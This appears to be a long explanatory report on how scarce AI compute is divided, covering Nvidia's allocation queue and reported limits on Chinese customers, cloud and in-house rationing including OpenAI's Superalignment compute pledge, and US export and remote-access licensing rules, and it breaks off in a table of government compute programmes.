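Samsung also rations capacity by price. *Samsung hikes chipmaking prices by up to 15pc on demand spike*, in The Standard, cites two unnamed people as saying that in July the company charged Chinese and American customers 10–15% more for its 4-nanometre process than a month earlier, and Taiwanese customers 5–10% more. Samsung still could not fill every Chinese order, because it had to serve US customers and keep some capacity for its own chips. One of its 4-nanometre lines makes processors for Qualcomm and the bottom layer of Samsung's own high-bandwidth memory, so Samsung competes with its customers for the same machines. The company declined to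 comment on the price rises.

### Nvidia's queue

In February 2024, after Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than tripled in a year, Huang said that the company allocates its chips fairly, Fortune (2024) reported. He gave a fuller account in the April 2026 interview. According to a summary on SemiWiki, Nvidia first looks at customers' demand forecasts and purchase orders, then checks whether their data centres are ready, and fills orders on a first-come, first-served basis. A customer whose data centre isn't finished may have to wait. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder* (2026) reports that Huang also said other chip companies raise their prices when demand rises but Nvidia does not.

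An invented case shows how much the readiness check matters. Nvidia has 900 racks to ship. Customer A orders 600, then B orders 600, then C orders 300. B's data centre has no power yet. C would pay the highest price and A the lowest.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival only | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Order of arrival, finished sites first | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| Highest bidder first | 0 | 600 | 300 |

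Under Huang's rule, C uses 300 racks that would otherwise sit in B's warehouse. Companies that secured land and electricity early also benefit, as do those with enough money to order before they are sure of their own customers. Nvidia itself judges which sites are ready.

Amazon's experience is hard to reconcile with this account. In 2026, Amazon stored racks while its sites did not yet have power. If Nvidia always supplied finished sites first, some of those racks should have gone to other buyers. Nvidia may have believed Amazon's sites were nearly ready, or it may make exceptions for its largest customers.

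When chip rents rise, Nvidia's stable prices make a place in its queue more valuable. As rents rose in 2026, a cloud company that bought B300s at an unchanged price could charge its customers much more to use them. Nvidia would collect more of that gain if it auctioned its chips. Instead, it leaves the gain to buyers and chooses which buyers get it. Nvidia may still profit in the long run if grateful customers are less likely to switch to a rival.

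Not everyone believes that the queue works as Huang describes. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, finds his explanation disingenuous. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang has always watched closely how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud customers. This suggests some discretion, since a purely mechanical queue would need little attention from the chief executive. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, told financial analysts in September 2024, partly as a joke, that he and Elon Musk had once spent a dinner begging Huang for GPUs. Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip start-up Groq, told *The Wall Street Journal* that year that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if they dealt with its competitors. Groq was one of those competitors, and Ross's account of buyers' fears does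 not show that Nvidia delayed any orders.

In November 2026 critics raised almost the opposite concern, that Nvidia had too many chips. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia's hardware had become too expensive even for some major cloud companies while an "avalanche" of wafers and memory was on its way. Huang reportedly responded by financing more deals with smaller cloud companies, which led to speculation that Nvidia had kept prices high to create an illusion of scarcity. Rental prices give little support to that idea, because most were still rising in late November. The financing deals also give Nvidia a stake in the success of some of the customers waiting for its chips, and outsiders can't check whether those customers wait as long as the rest.

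Competition authorities have examined whether AI chip suppliers treat customers unfairly. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, France's competition authority listed supply restrictions and discrimination between customers among the risks from these suppliers, without finding that Nvidia had done either. Later that year, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit. In September 2025, China's market regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which China approved in 2020 on condition that Nvidia supply Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The finding is weak evidence of how Nvidia treats customers elsewhere, because US export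 controls have since made that condition hard to meet and China announced the finding during trade talks with Washington.

### Six million cards on order

Three reports in November 2026, all relying on unnamed sources, bear on Nvidia's claim that it allocates chips fairly. One concerned the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia can sell to China without an export licence. Chinese companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have ordered about six million of these cards, worth roughly $70 billion, but expect to receive only tens of thousands, or about 1%, within four months. The Standard took these figures from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the matter.

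The 1% figure covers only the first months of production. Exame's *Clientes chineses esperam receber só 1% dos chips Nvidia encomendados* (2026) notes that it is the buyers' expectation, not an Nvidia schedule. One buyer estimates internally that Nvidia will deliver close to 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, or about 12% of the orders. That is slightly more than Nvidia had reportedly led its partners to expect, since a source told Reuters in October that they might get only 5–10% of what they had requested, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Another source said that Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, half the number Chinese companies had ordered.

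Nvidia's priorities seem to explain part of the shortfall. When a company can sell everything it makes, its choice of products also affects which customers go short. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* says that Nvidia will probably use most of its TSMC capacity for its Rubin chips from 2027. Exame adds that Nvidia favours its more profitable chips.

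The orders may be inflated, because buyers often request more than they need when they expect to get only part of it. But China does have a shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts this year's supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at up to 3.5 million and demand at well over 5 million.

An Nvidia spokesman, asked about the 1% figure, declined to discuss shipment numbers and blamed "outdated" US export controls and China's own limits on imports, according to Stockton in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Chinese companies want this card instead of a better one because of the US controls, but the card itself is exempt, so the controls don't explain why Nvidia will make so few.

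### The 51% rule

On 3 November the *Financial Times*, citing five people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware says that sales and regional teams passed on the instruction verbally, and that it applies worldwide but only to new deals. However, World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半* cites a report in The Information that the instruction is so far non-binding guidance.

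An unwritten percentage limit leaves its scope unclear. Suppose a cloud company rents 8,000 of its 10,000 GPUs to Chinese customers under existing leases and wants to add another 10,000. If a 49% limit covers only the new GPUs, the company can rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, who would then have 12,900 of 20,000, or 65%. If the limit covers all the company's GPUs, Chinese customers can have at most 9,800, including only 1,800 of the new ones. Nvidia would also have to specify whether the limit applies to chips or revenue. If Chinese customers paid 20% more per GPU, 49% of the chips would bring in about 54% of the revenue.

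The instruction added to other restrictions. Nvidia had already cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, and it now requires Southeast Asian companies that want to become official cloud partners to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. One Singapore-based company told the *Financial Times* that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States, so such a provider may have to shrink even if it has broken no law.

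Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked about it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. It said that US policy encourages cloud companies to build on American infrastructure and "to win business everywhere they can", which fits poorly with the reported limit on Chinese business. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she did not know of the report and asked for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment.

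### The halt in Southeast Asia

In late November, Nvidia reportedly stopped its manufacturing partners from shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro had told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a reprint of a *Financial Times* story based on three unnamed sources. Nvidia declined to comment, and Dell and Supermicro did not respond.

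The *Financial Times*' sources said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) describes it as temporary and cites a person who said Nvidia has a way to release the delayed servers eventually, but gave no date. This account is second-hand and therefore weaker evidence than the *Financial Times* story, though the two don't contradict each other.

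The halt followed the US licensing rule of November 2026. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* says data centres already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. A cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply. Nvidia had good reason to be careful, because servers are hard to recover once they have shipped. But the halt covers four countries, so it also affects buyers with no Chinese customers.

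American companies may be among them. Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, has announced two Malaysian data centres to support OpenAI's operations and has agreed to rent Nvidia-powered compute in the region to Meta. Aolani, a Singapore company, planned to lease compute to ByteDance, but some of Aolani's bankers have already stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance may drop the deal. A cloud company can fail while it waits for its servers, so even a temporary halt may permanently change who owns compute in the region.

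### What cloud companies keep for themselves

Cloud companies ration compute mainly through long contracts. Customers that commit to pay for several years get reserved capacity, and others compete for what remains. In spring 2026, Google Cloud had signed contracts for about $460 billion of services it had not yet delivered, which would take almost six years to deliver at its quarterly revenue of $20 billion. Some of these contracts cover services other than AI, so the figure is a rough guide to how much future capacity Google has promised.

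The largest AI developers have signed many such contracts. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI signed with Amazon in February. Epoch AI thinks these two developers are the most likely cause of the tight supply and of a roughly 30% rise in GPU rents early in the year. Smaller renters, who had no say in those deals, had to pay the higher rents.

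Cloud companies also have to choose between outside customers and their own products. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on an earnings call in January 2026 that Microsoft first supplied its own applications, such as Copilot, then its research teams, and gave what was left to Azure, its cloud business. Azure's revenue had grown 39% over the year. Hood said growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

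Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, but that share includes the compute that runs Gemini, Google's own family of models, for business customers. A company that wants to rent TPUs for its own workloads therefore competes for compute with Google Cloud's Gemini customers, as well as with Google Search and Google DeepMind.

In March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted, and the shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal projects. Thubron, in *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI for customer service*, wrote that Meta used Gemini for customer service, coding, scam detection and removing harmful posts, and that Google's limits were reportedly still in place.

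The available evidence suggests that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because of a real shortage, though Google might also have welcomed a chance to slow a rival in advertising. Mint's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models* reports that Google had also limited several other clients, though less severely, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said a lack of compute had held back the cloud division's growth. Google also tightened limits for ordinary Gemini subscribers, replacing a cap on the number of prompts with one that depends on the complexity of the request and the length of the conversation. Meta had asked for an exceptionally large amount of compute, so it would have lost the most under many neutral rules, including max-min fairness. But Google hasn't published its rule, and the account of the dispute comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*.

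Meta moved content moderation and safety work to Muse Spark, a model from its own lab. A smaller customer without a lab would have had to find another supplier or do less of this work.

### Dividing compute inside an AI developer

An AI developer has to divide its compute between research and serving users. Research includes many experiments and then the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Epoch AI has found that the final run takes less than 30% of research compute.

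Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving users. If less than 30% of the research money went to final training runs, those runs cost under $1.5 billion, or at most about a fifth of the total. That would leave at least $3.5 billion for other research, including tests of ideas that never reached a product. Whoever divides that money has a large influence on which ideas the company tries.

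A company short of compute may be tempted to cut research first, because serving users brings in revenue immediately, while an experiment may take a year to bring in any, if it ever does. But the company's next model depends on that research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called dividing GPUs within the company "pain and suffering" in an October 2025 interview. He said that Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, set the split between products and research. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share, and a small operations team moved GPUs between projects day to day.

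Meta divides its compute between its main AI lab and the systems that select posts and advertisements. Outsiders estimate that each had roughly half in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg then promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" while recruiting researchers for it. Making compute part of a job offer gives sought-after researchers some say in where it goes. Epoch AI thinks Meta's allocation may have since shifted strongly towards the lab.

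Safety research competes for the same chips but usually brings in no direct revenue. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. To protect this work, the company publicly pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to it over four years.

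The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research had become harder and harder to do. Later that month, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Leike's statement independently supports the claim that the team was short of compute, but not *Fortune*'s claim about how much it received.

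The pledge was also much smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it would obtain later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of that year, so a fifth would be about 20,000. That would have been 5% of OpenAI's compute a year later and just over 1% by the end of 2025. The pledge would have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI didn't publish the total or a timetable, so nobody outside the company could have said in 2023 how many chips the team was due.

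### Ordinary rationing or private power?

Much of this looks like what any supplier does in a shortage. Samsung serves established customers first, Google limits its largest user, and Nvidia prefers buyers who can plug in their machines. US law generally lets companies choose their customers, unless they do so to gain or keep a monopoly. Long-term contracts shut some buyers out, but they also help pay for the factories that should end the shortage. Buyers also have alternatives. Anthropic relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, and some chip designers who can't get enough capacity at TSMC have turned to Samsung.

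Those alternatives depend on many of the same suppliers as Nvidia. Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips all need TSMC's advanced wafers and memory from three makers, so a customer that leaves Nvidia's queue often joins another one for the same inputs. When a few companies control an essential input, their private decisions affect people who have no contract with them. European law partly recognises this. It bars a dominant company from putting some customers at a disadvantage by giving them worse terms than others in an equivalent position, unless it can justify the difference.

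The charge of unreviewed power is weakest in the case of Google and Meta, because Google was clearly short of compute itself and limited other customers too, and Meta had the money and staff to replace what it lost. Samsung's quotas also have a clear commercial purpose, though they could leave small chip designers with no alternative.

Nvidia's reported 51% limit is harder to defend as rationing. It restricts, by nationality, whom a cloud company may serve with chips it has already paid for, rather than dividing a fixed number of chips among buyers. Nvidia reportedly gave the instruction before the November US rule took effect, so some partners had to turn away customers they could still lawfully serve. Political pressure from Washington may explain Nvidia's caution. But an affected company has nobody to appeal to, because Nvidia hasn't acknowledged the limit and no US official has made a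 decision about that company's business.

A cloud customer can sue a supplier that breaks a signed contract, but when OpenAI divided compute among its own teams, the Superalignment team had only the company's public promise. Most of OpenAI's internal choices are like the budget changes that ordinary companies routinely make between departments without outside review. The 20% pledge was different because OpenAI had offered it to the public as a reason to trust the company.

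Publishing allocation decisions in full would reveal customers' plans to their competitors and could teach buyers how to inflate their requests. A more limited review could avoid most of this. Nvidia could put its criteria in writing, including any limit on Chinese business, and let an independent auditor confidentially compare its shipments with its order book. An AI developer that promised compute to safety research could have an auditor check, also confidentially, how many chip-hours the research received. A customer or safety team that received less than it was due under the stated rules would then have evidence of it, though neither audit would determine who deserves the chips.

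## How do governments decide who may buy, rent or use AI chips?

Governments restrict who may buy or rent AI chips, and chipmakers and cloud companies divide up scarce compute within those limits. Some governments also give researchers and start-ups access to publicly funded machines. The most important restrictions are American, because US law covers the leading chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. For years these restrictions clearly covered buying chips, but it was unclear whether they covered renting them. Since November 2026 they have also covered large-scale rentals.

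### Which chips the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. When it first restricted AI chips in October 2022, it considered a chip's processing speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A year later, BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimetres. The thresholds below come from Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

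| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, far above the first limit. Its die covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The density test stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. If Nvidia divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, but the density would still be 19 and each chip would need a licence. If Nvidia divided it into ten, each chip would have a TPP just below 1,600 and be under every limit in the table. Buyers would have to connect ten times as many chips, which would slow down most large jobs.

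Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below these limits. Its TPP of about 2,370 is 1% below one threshold for the lower category, and its density of about 2.9 is 9% below another. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it directly, so officials keep some discretion despite the fixed thresholds. That August the government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

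### How licensing works

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to a restricted destination applies for a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Officials start from either a presumption of approval, granting the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, or a presumption of denial, refusing it unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the October 2023 rules applied a presumption of denial to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and generally applied a presumption of approval to a wider group that included Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

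US export controls on chips depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese, so a Chinese buyer can't avoid the controls by opening a foreign branch. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The controls continue to apply after the first sale, so a later shipment to another country may need its own licence.

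Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to supply AI chips to any buyer in about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run on American technology and that the rule would simplify licensing for large and small orders. The rule put countries into three groups.

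| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Japan, the United Kingdom, Taiwan | Few limits |
| Middle group | India, Singapore, Poland, Brazil | A cap for each country of about 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial |

Companies in the middle group could get more chips by meeting security standards, and a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. Small orders didn't count towards the cap. Each recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Ten recipients that used the whole exemption for three years could have imported about 51,000 H100s, as many as the country's cap allowed. The caps would therefore have limited large data centres much more than they limited a country's total.

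The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, as Mondaq's *New export control rule regulates global diffusion of artificial intelligence* explains. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists the reasons BIS gave, which included the burden on industry and the anger of countries relegated to the second tier. BIS then relied on guidance, such as advice to look closely at foreign data centres larger than 10 megawatts, until it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

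### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them abroad. BIS published a rule against this on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so the public can still comment on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the deadline as 19 January 2027.

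A supplier now needs a licence to provide controlled chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from the embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of compute. A law firm's blog post in National Law Review (2026) calculates that this limit equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

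Those 223 B300s are only about as fast as 560 H100s at 8-bit precision, so the limit is tighter for newer chips. When a chip's TPP depends on the bit length of the numbers it processes, US rules use the highest value, which for the B300 comes from 4-bit numbers.

Chinese AI developers have sought to rent far more computing power than the limit. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia, and that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs in Europe. If those were B200s, a cluster of 8,000 would have 24 times the TPP the rule allows without a licence.

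TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a day would exceed it, but one that rented 700 for a year would not, even though it would get about 255 times as much computing.

An older control, from 2023, may also apply. BIS now interprets it to require a licence when one Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. The table shows how the two tests apply to a single Chinese customer.

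| H100s in the data centre | H100s the customer uses | TPP used | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.3 million | No | No |

A licence is required if the answer to either question is yes. An operator can't avoid the 12 million limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network.

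It is less clear whether BIS adds up the compute of different customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests that five unrelated Chinese customers with 200 H100s each would together exceed the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead describes the limit in terms of compute for one company and advises operators to track each customer group. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would use the combined total.

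### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier selling to a data centre operator has to find out who will use the data centre. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the operator's records of customer checks, including whether Chinese owners control any customer directly or indirectly. If the operator refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

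The checks must also cover work a customer does for someone else. A Japanese company could lawfully rent the chips for its own use, but a licence may be needed if it uses them to train or provide models for a Chinese company.

Operators have their own duties after the chips arrive. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips stay in Norway, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

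American cloud companies also need licences for their foreign data centres, so Oracle would apparently need one for its deal with Tencent. According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without needing a licence under this rule.

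The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as software that chooses the next video on a social media site. The data centre must not also use that compute to generate text, images or anything else new, and the supplier must report the arrangement. Katten warns that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict this exemption by stating that such operators will need a licence after 90 days.

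Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have the same 90-day period, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS has promised to judge applications case by case but hasn't published the factors it will consider. Legal 500 notes that BIS also hasn't explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the deadline passes. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

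BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make advanced chips to other companies' designs, because a Chinese company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have them made abroad. The tighter rules affect designers outside China too. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of trusted status and face immediate disruption unless they already hold the other.

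### Five more countries

The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where almost every buyer needs a licence. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. A Thai university that wants its own H100s will generally need a licence, even if it has no Chinese partners. A company headquartered in the United States does not need one, provided that the supplier reports each transaction to BIS in the following month.

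For these five countries, BIS will consider US security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation on enforcement, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). A buyer's chances of getting a licence therefore depend partly on its government. Local cloud companies must also wait for licences that their American competitors don't need, which gives those competitors an advantage with customers who want compute soon.

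Buyers in the United Arab Emirates get better terms. Most need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve their applications, and some named companies don't need one. Legal 500 traces these terms to changes BIS made in July 2026.

### The first effects on supply and prices

The rule seems to be why thousands of B300s came up for sale in November. Jack Duhamel, president of the chip marketplace GPU Mart, and two unnamed people linked the two directly, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*, which cites CNBC.

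The rule may not have caused all of the 7% fall in B300 rents that month. The higher rent dates from more than two weeks before the announcement on 16 November, and reports that Nvidia had told cloud companies to limit their Chinese business came out in between. Something earlier also drove up the price of B300 systems inside China. Tom's Hardware reports that one sold for $2.8 million there in October, against about $600,000 elsewhere, and the later price was only slightly higher, at about $3 million.

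In Southeast Asia, the clearest early effect has been delay. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Before committing money, lenders want to know when the chips will arrive. But some Malaysian data centre deals were on hold even before the rule, and Nvidia's own halt on shipments to the region makes it hard to isolate the rule's effect.

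Chinese companies that already rent chips abroad can generally keep using them until February 2027, so any effect on their ability to train models will appear later than the effect on chip sales.

### The case for the rule

BIS (2026) argues that banning chip shipments to China achieves little if Chinese companies can use the same chips over a network. The strongest example is Moonshot AI. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk attributes the claim to the White House. If it is true, a leading Chinese developer used chips it could not legally have imported.

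The five countries are a plausible place to start. Hendrichs says that in most reported cases from the last two years, chips or computing power reached Chinese companies through Southeast Asia. Indonesia has no dedicated export control law, and Thailand hasn't fully implemented its own. The evidence against Brazil is thinner. Fedasiuk calls it the outlier and suggests only that its corporate disclosure rules are weak.

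Renting also leaves the United States with more control than smuggling does, because a data centre can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. This could be an argument for licensing rentals instead of banning them, since customers who lose legal access may turn to smugglers. The security benefit therefore depends on how BIS uses its licences and whether it can detect evasion. Fedasiuk, who supports the rule, also expects enforcement to determine the result.

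### What operators and affected states object to

The law firm WilmerHale concludes that BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear. BIS used to advise cloud companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly give it the power to regulate such rentals. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

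BIS can reply that the rule controls chips and what buyers do with them, as export rules have long done. That argument is good when applied to new shipments, which suppliers can refuse to send. It is weaker when applied to a data centre whose chips have been abroad for years, because BIS would be licensing only the service.

Operators object even more to BIS's claim that the 2023 control already covered data centres used mainly by one Chinese company. On that reading, a company that signed such a lease in 2024, relying on the earlier advice, may have broken the law. BIS encourages these companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting.

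Critics also object to the size of the limit. At 12 million TPP, it is less than half the yearly exemption in the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned as too burdensome. But the old exemption counted chips shipped to any recipient in the middle group, while the new limit counts only compute that goes to companies from embargoed countries. Most data centres outside the five added countries will never reach the limit, but they will all have to show their suppliers who their customers are.

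The way the administration made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

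Singapore's government says it doesn't condone companies that use the country to get around foreign laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argues that sales figures exaggerate the problem. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics, but only 1% of the chips are in use there. Most go straight from the factory to other countries. Wong says the government knows exactly where the chips inside Singapore are and can help US officials inspect them.

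His figures show that billing data are a poor guide to where chips end up, but not what happened to the chips that went elsewhere. Inspections are limited too, because an inspector can count the servers in a room but needs customer records to find out who is using them from abroad. In June 2025, US officials carried out an on-site inspection at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that they now suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

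Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. Malaysia may have the most to lose of the five countries, because it built the most capacity in Southeast Asia and some of the demand came from China. The United States has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). None of the five governments had a vote on the rule, but they can comment on it or negotiate. Singapore has already begun talks about trusted access for its companies.

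### Selling chips directly to China

US policy on direct sales is looser for some chips than it was under President Biden. Katten describes the policy in November 2026 as a presumption of denial with a narrow exception for less powerful chips, which BIS considers case by case. To qualify for the exception, which dates from January 2026, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second.

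| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | No |

BIS limited bandwidth as well as speed, which closed the gap that had allowed exports of the H20, but it set both limits much higher. Eligible chips still need a licence. The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, and its sales of a chip to China may not exceed half its US sales of that chip. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a 25% tariff applies when they enter the country on their way to China.

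China wants its companies to buy AI chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, so it has its own reason to limit purchases of foreign ones. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials were reportedly told to block Nvidia's H200, and Beijing then approved some purchases with conditions.

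Few chips now seem to reach China under US licences. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips there, Mint reports. A US licence therefore does not guarantee a sale. Nvidia can still sell workstation cards such as the RTX Pro 5500 to China without a licence.

### Governments that hand out compute

Some governments also provide compute to people who can't afford commercial rents. Four of the largest programmes work quite differently.

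| Programme | What it offers | Main way of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States | Time on federal supercomputers and cloud credits from companies | Review of short research proposals |
| AI Research Resource (AIRR), United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, and a smaller machine called Dawn | Open calls, with a simpler route for small requests |
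| EuroHPC, European Union and partner countries | Time on shared supercomputers, including JUPITER, with about 24,000 GH200s | Quick checks for small requests and expert review for large ones |
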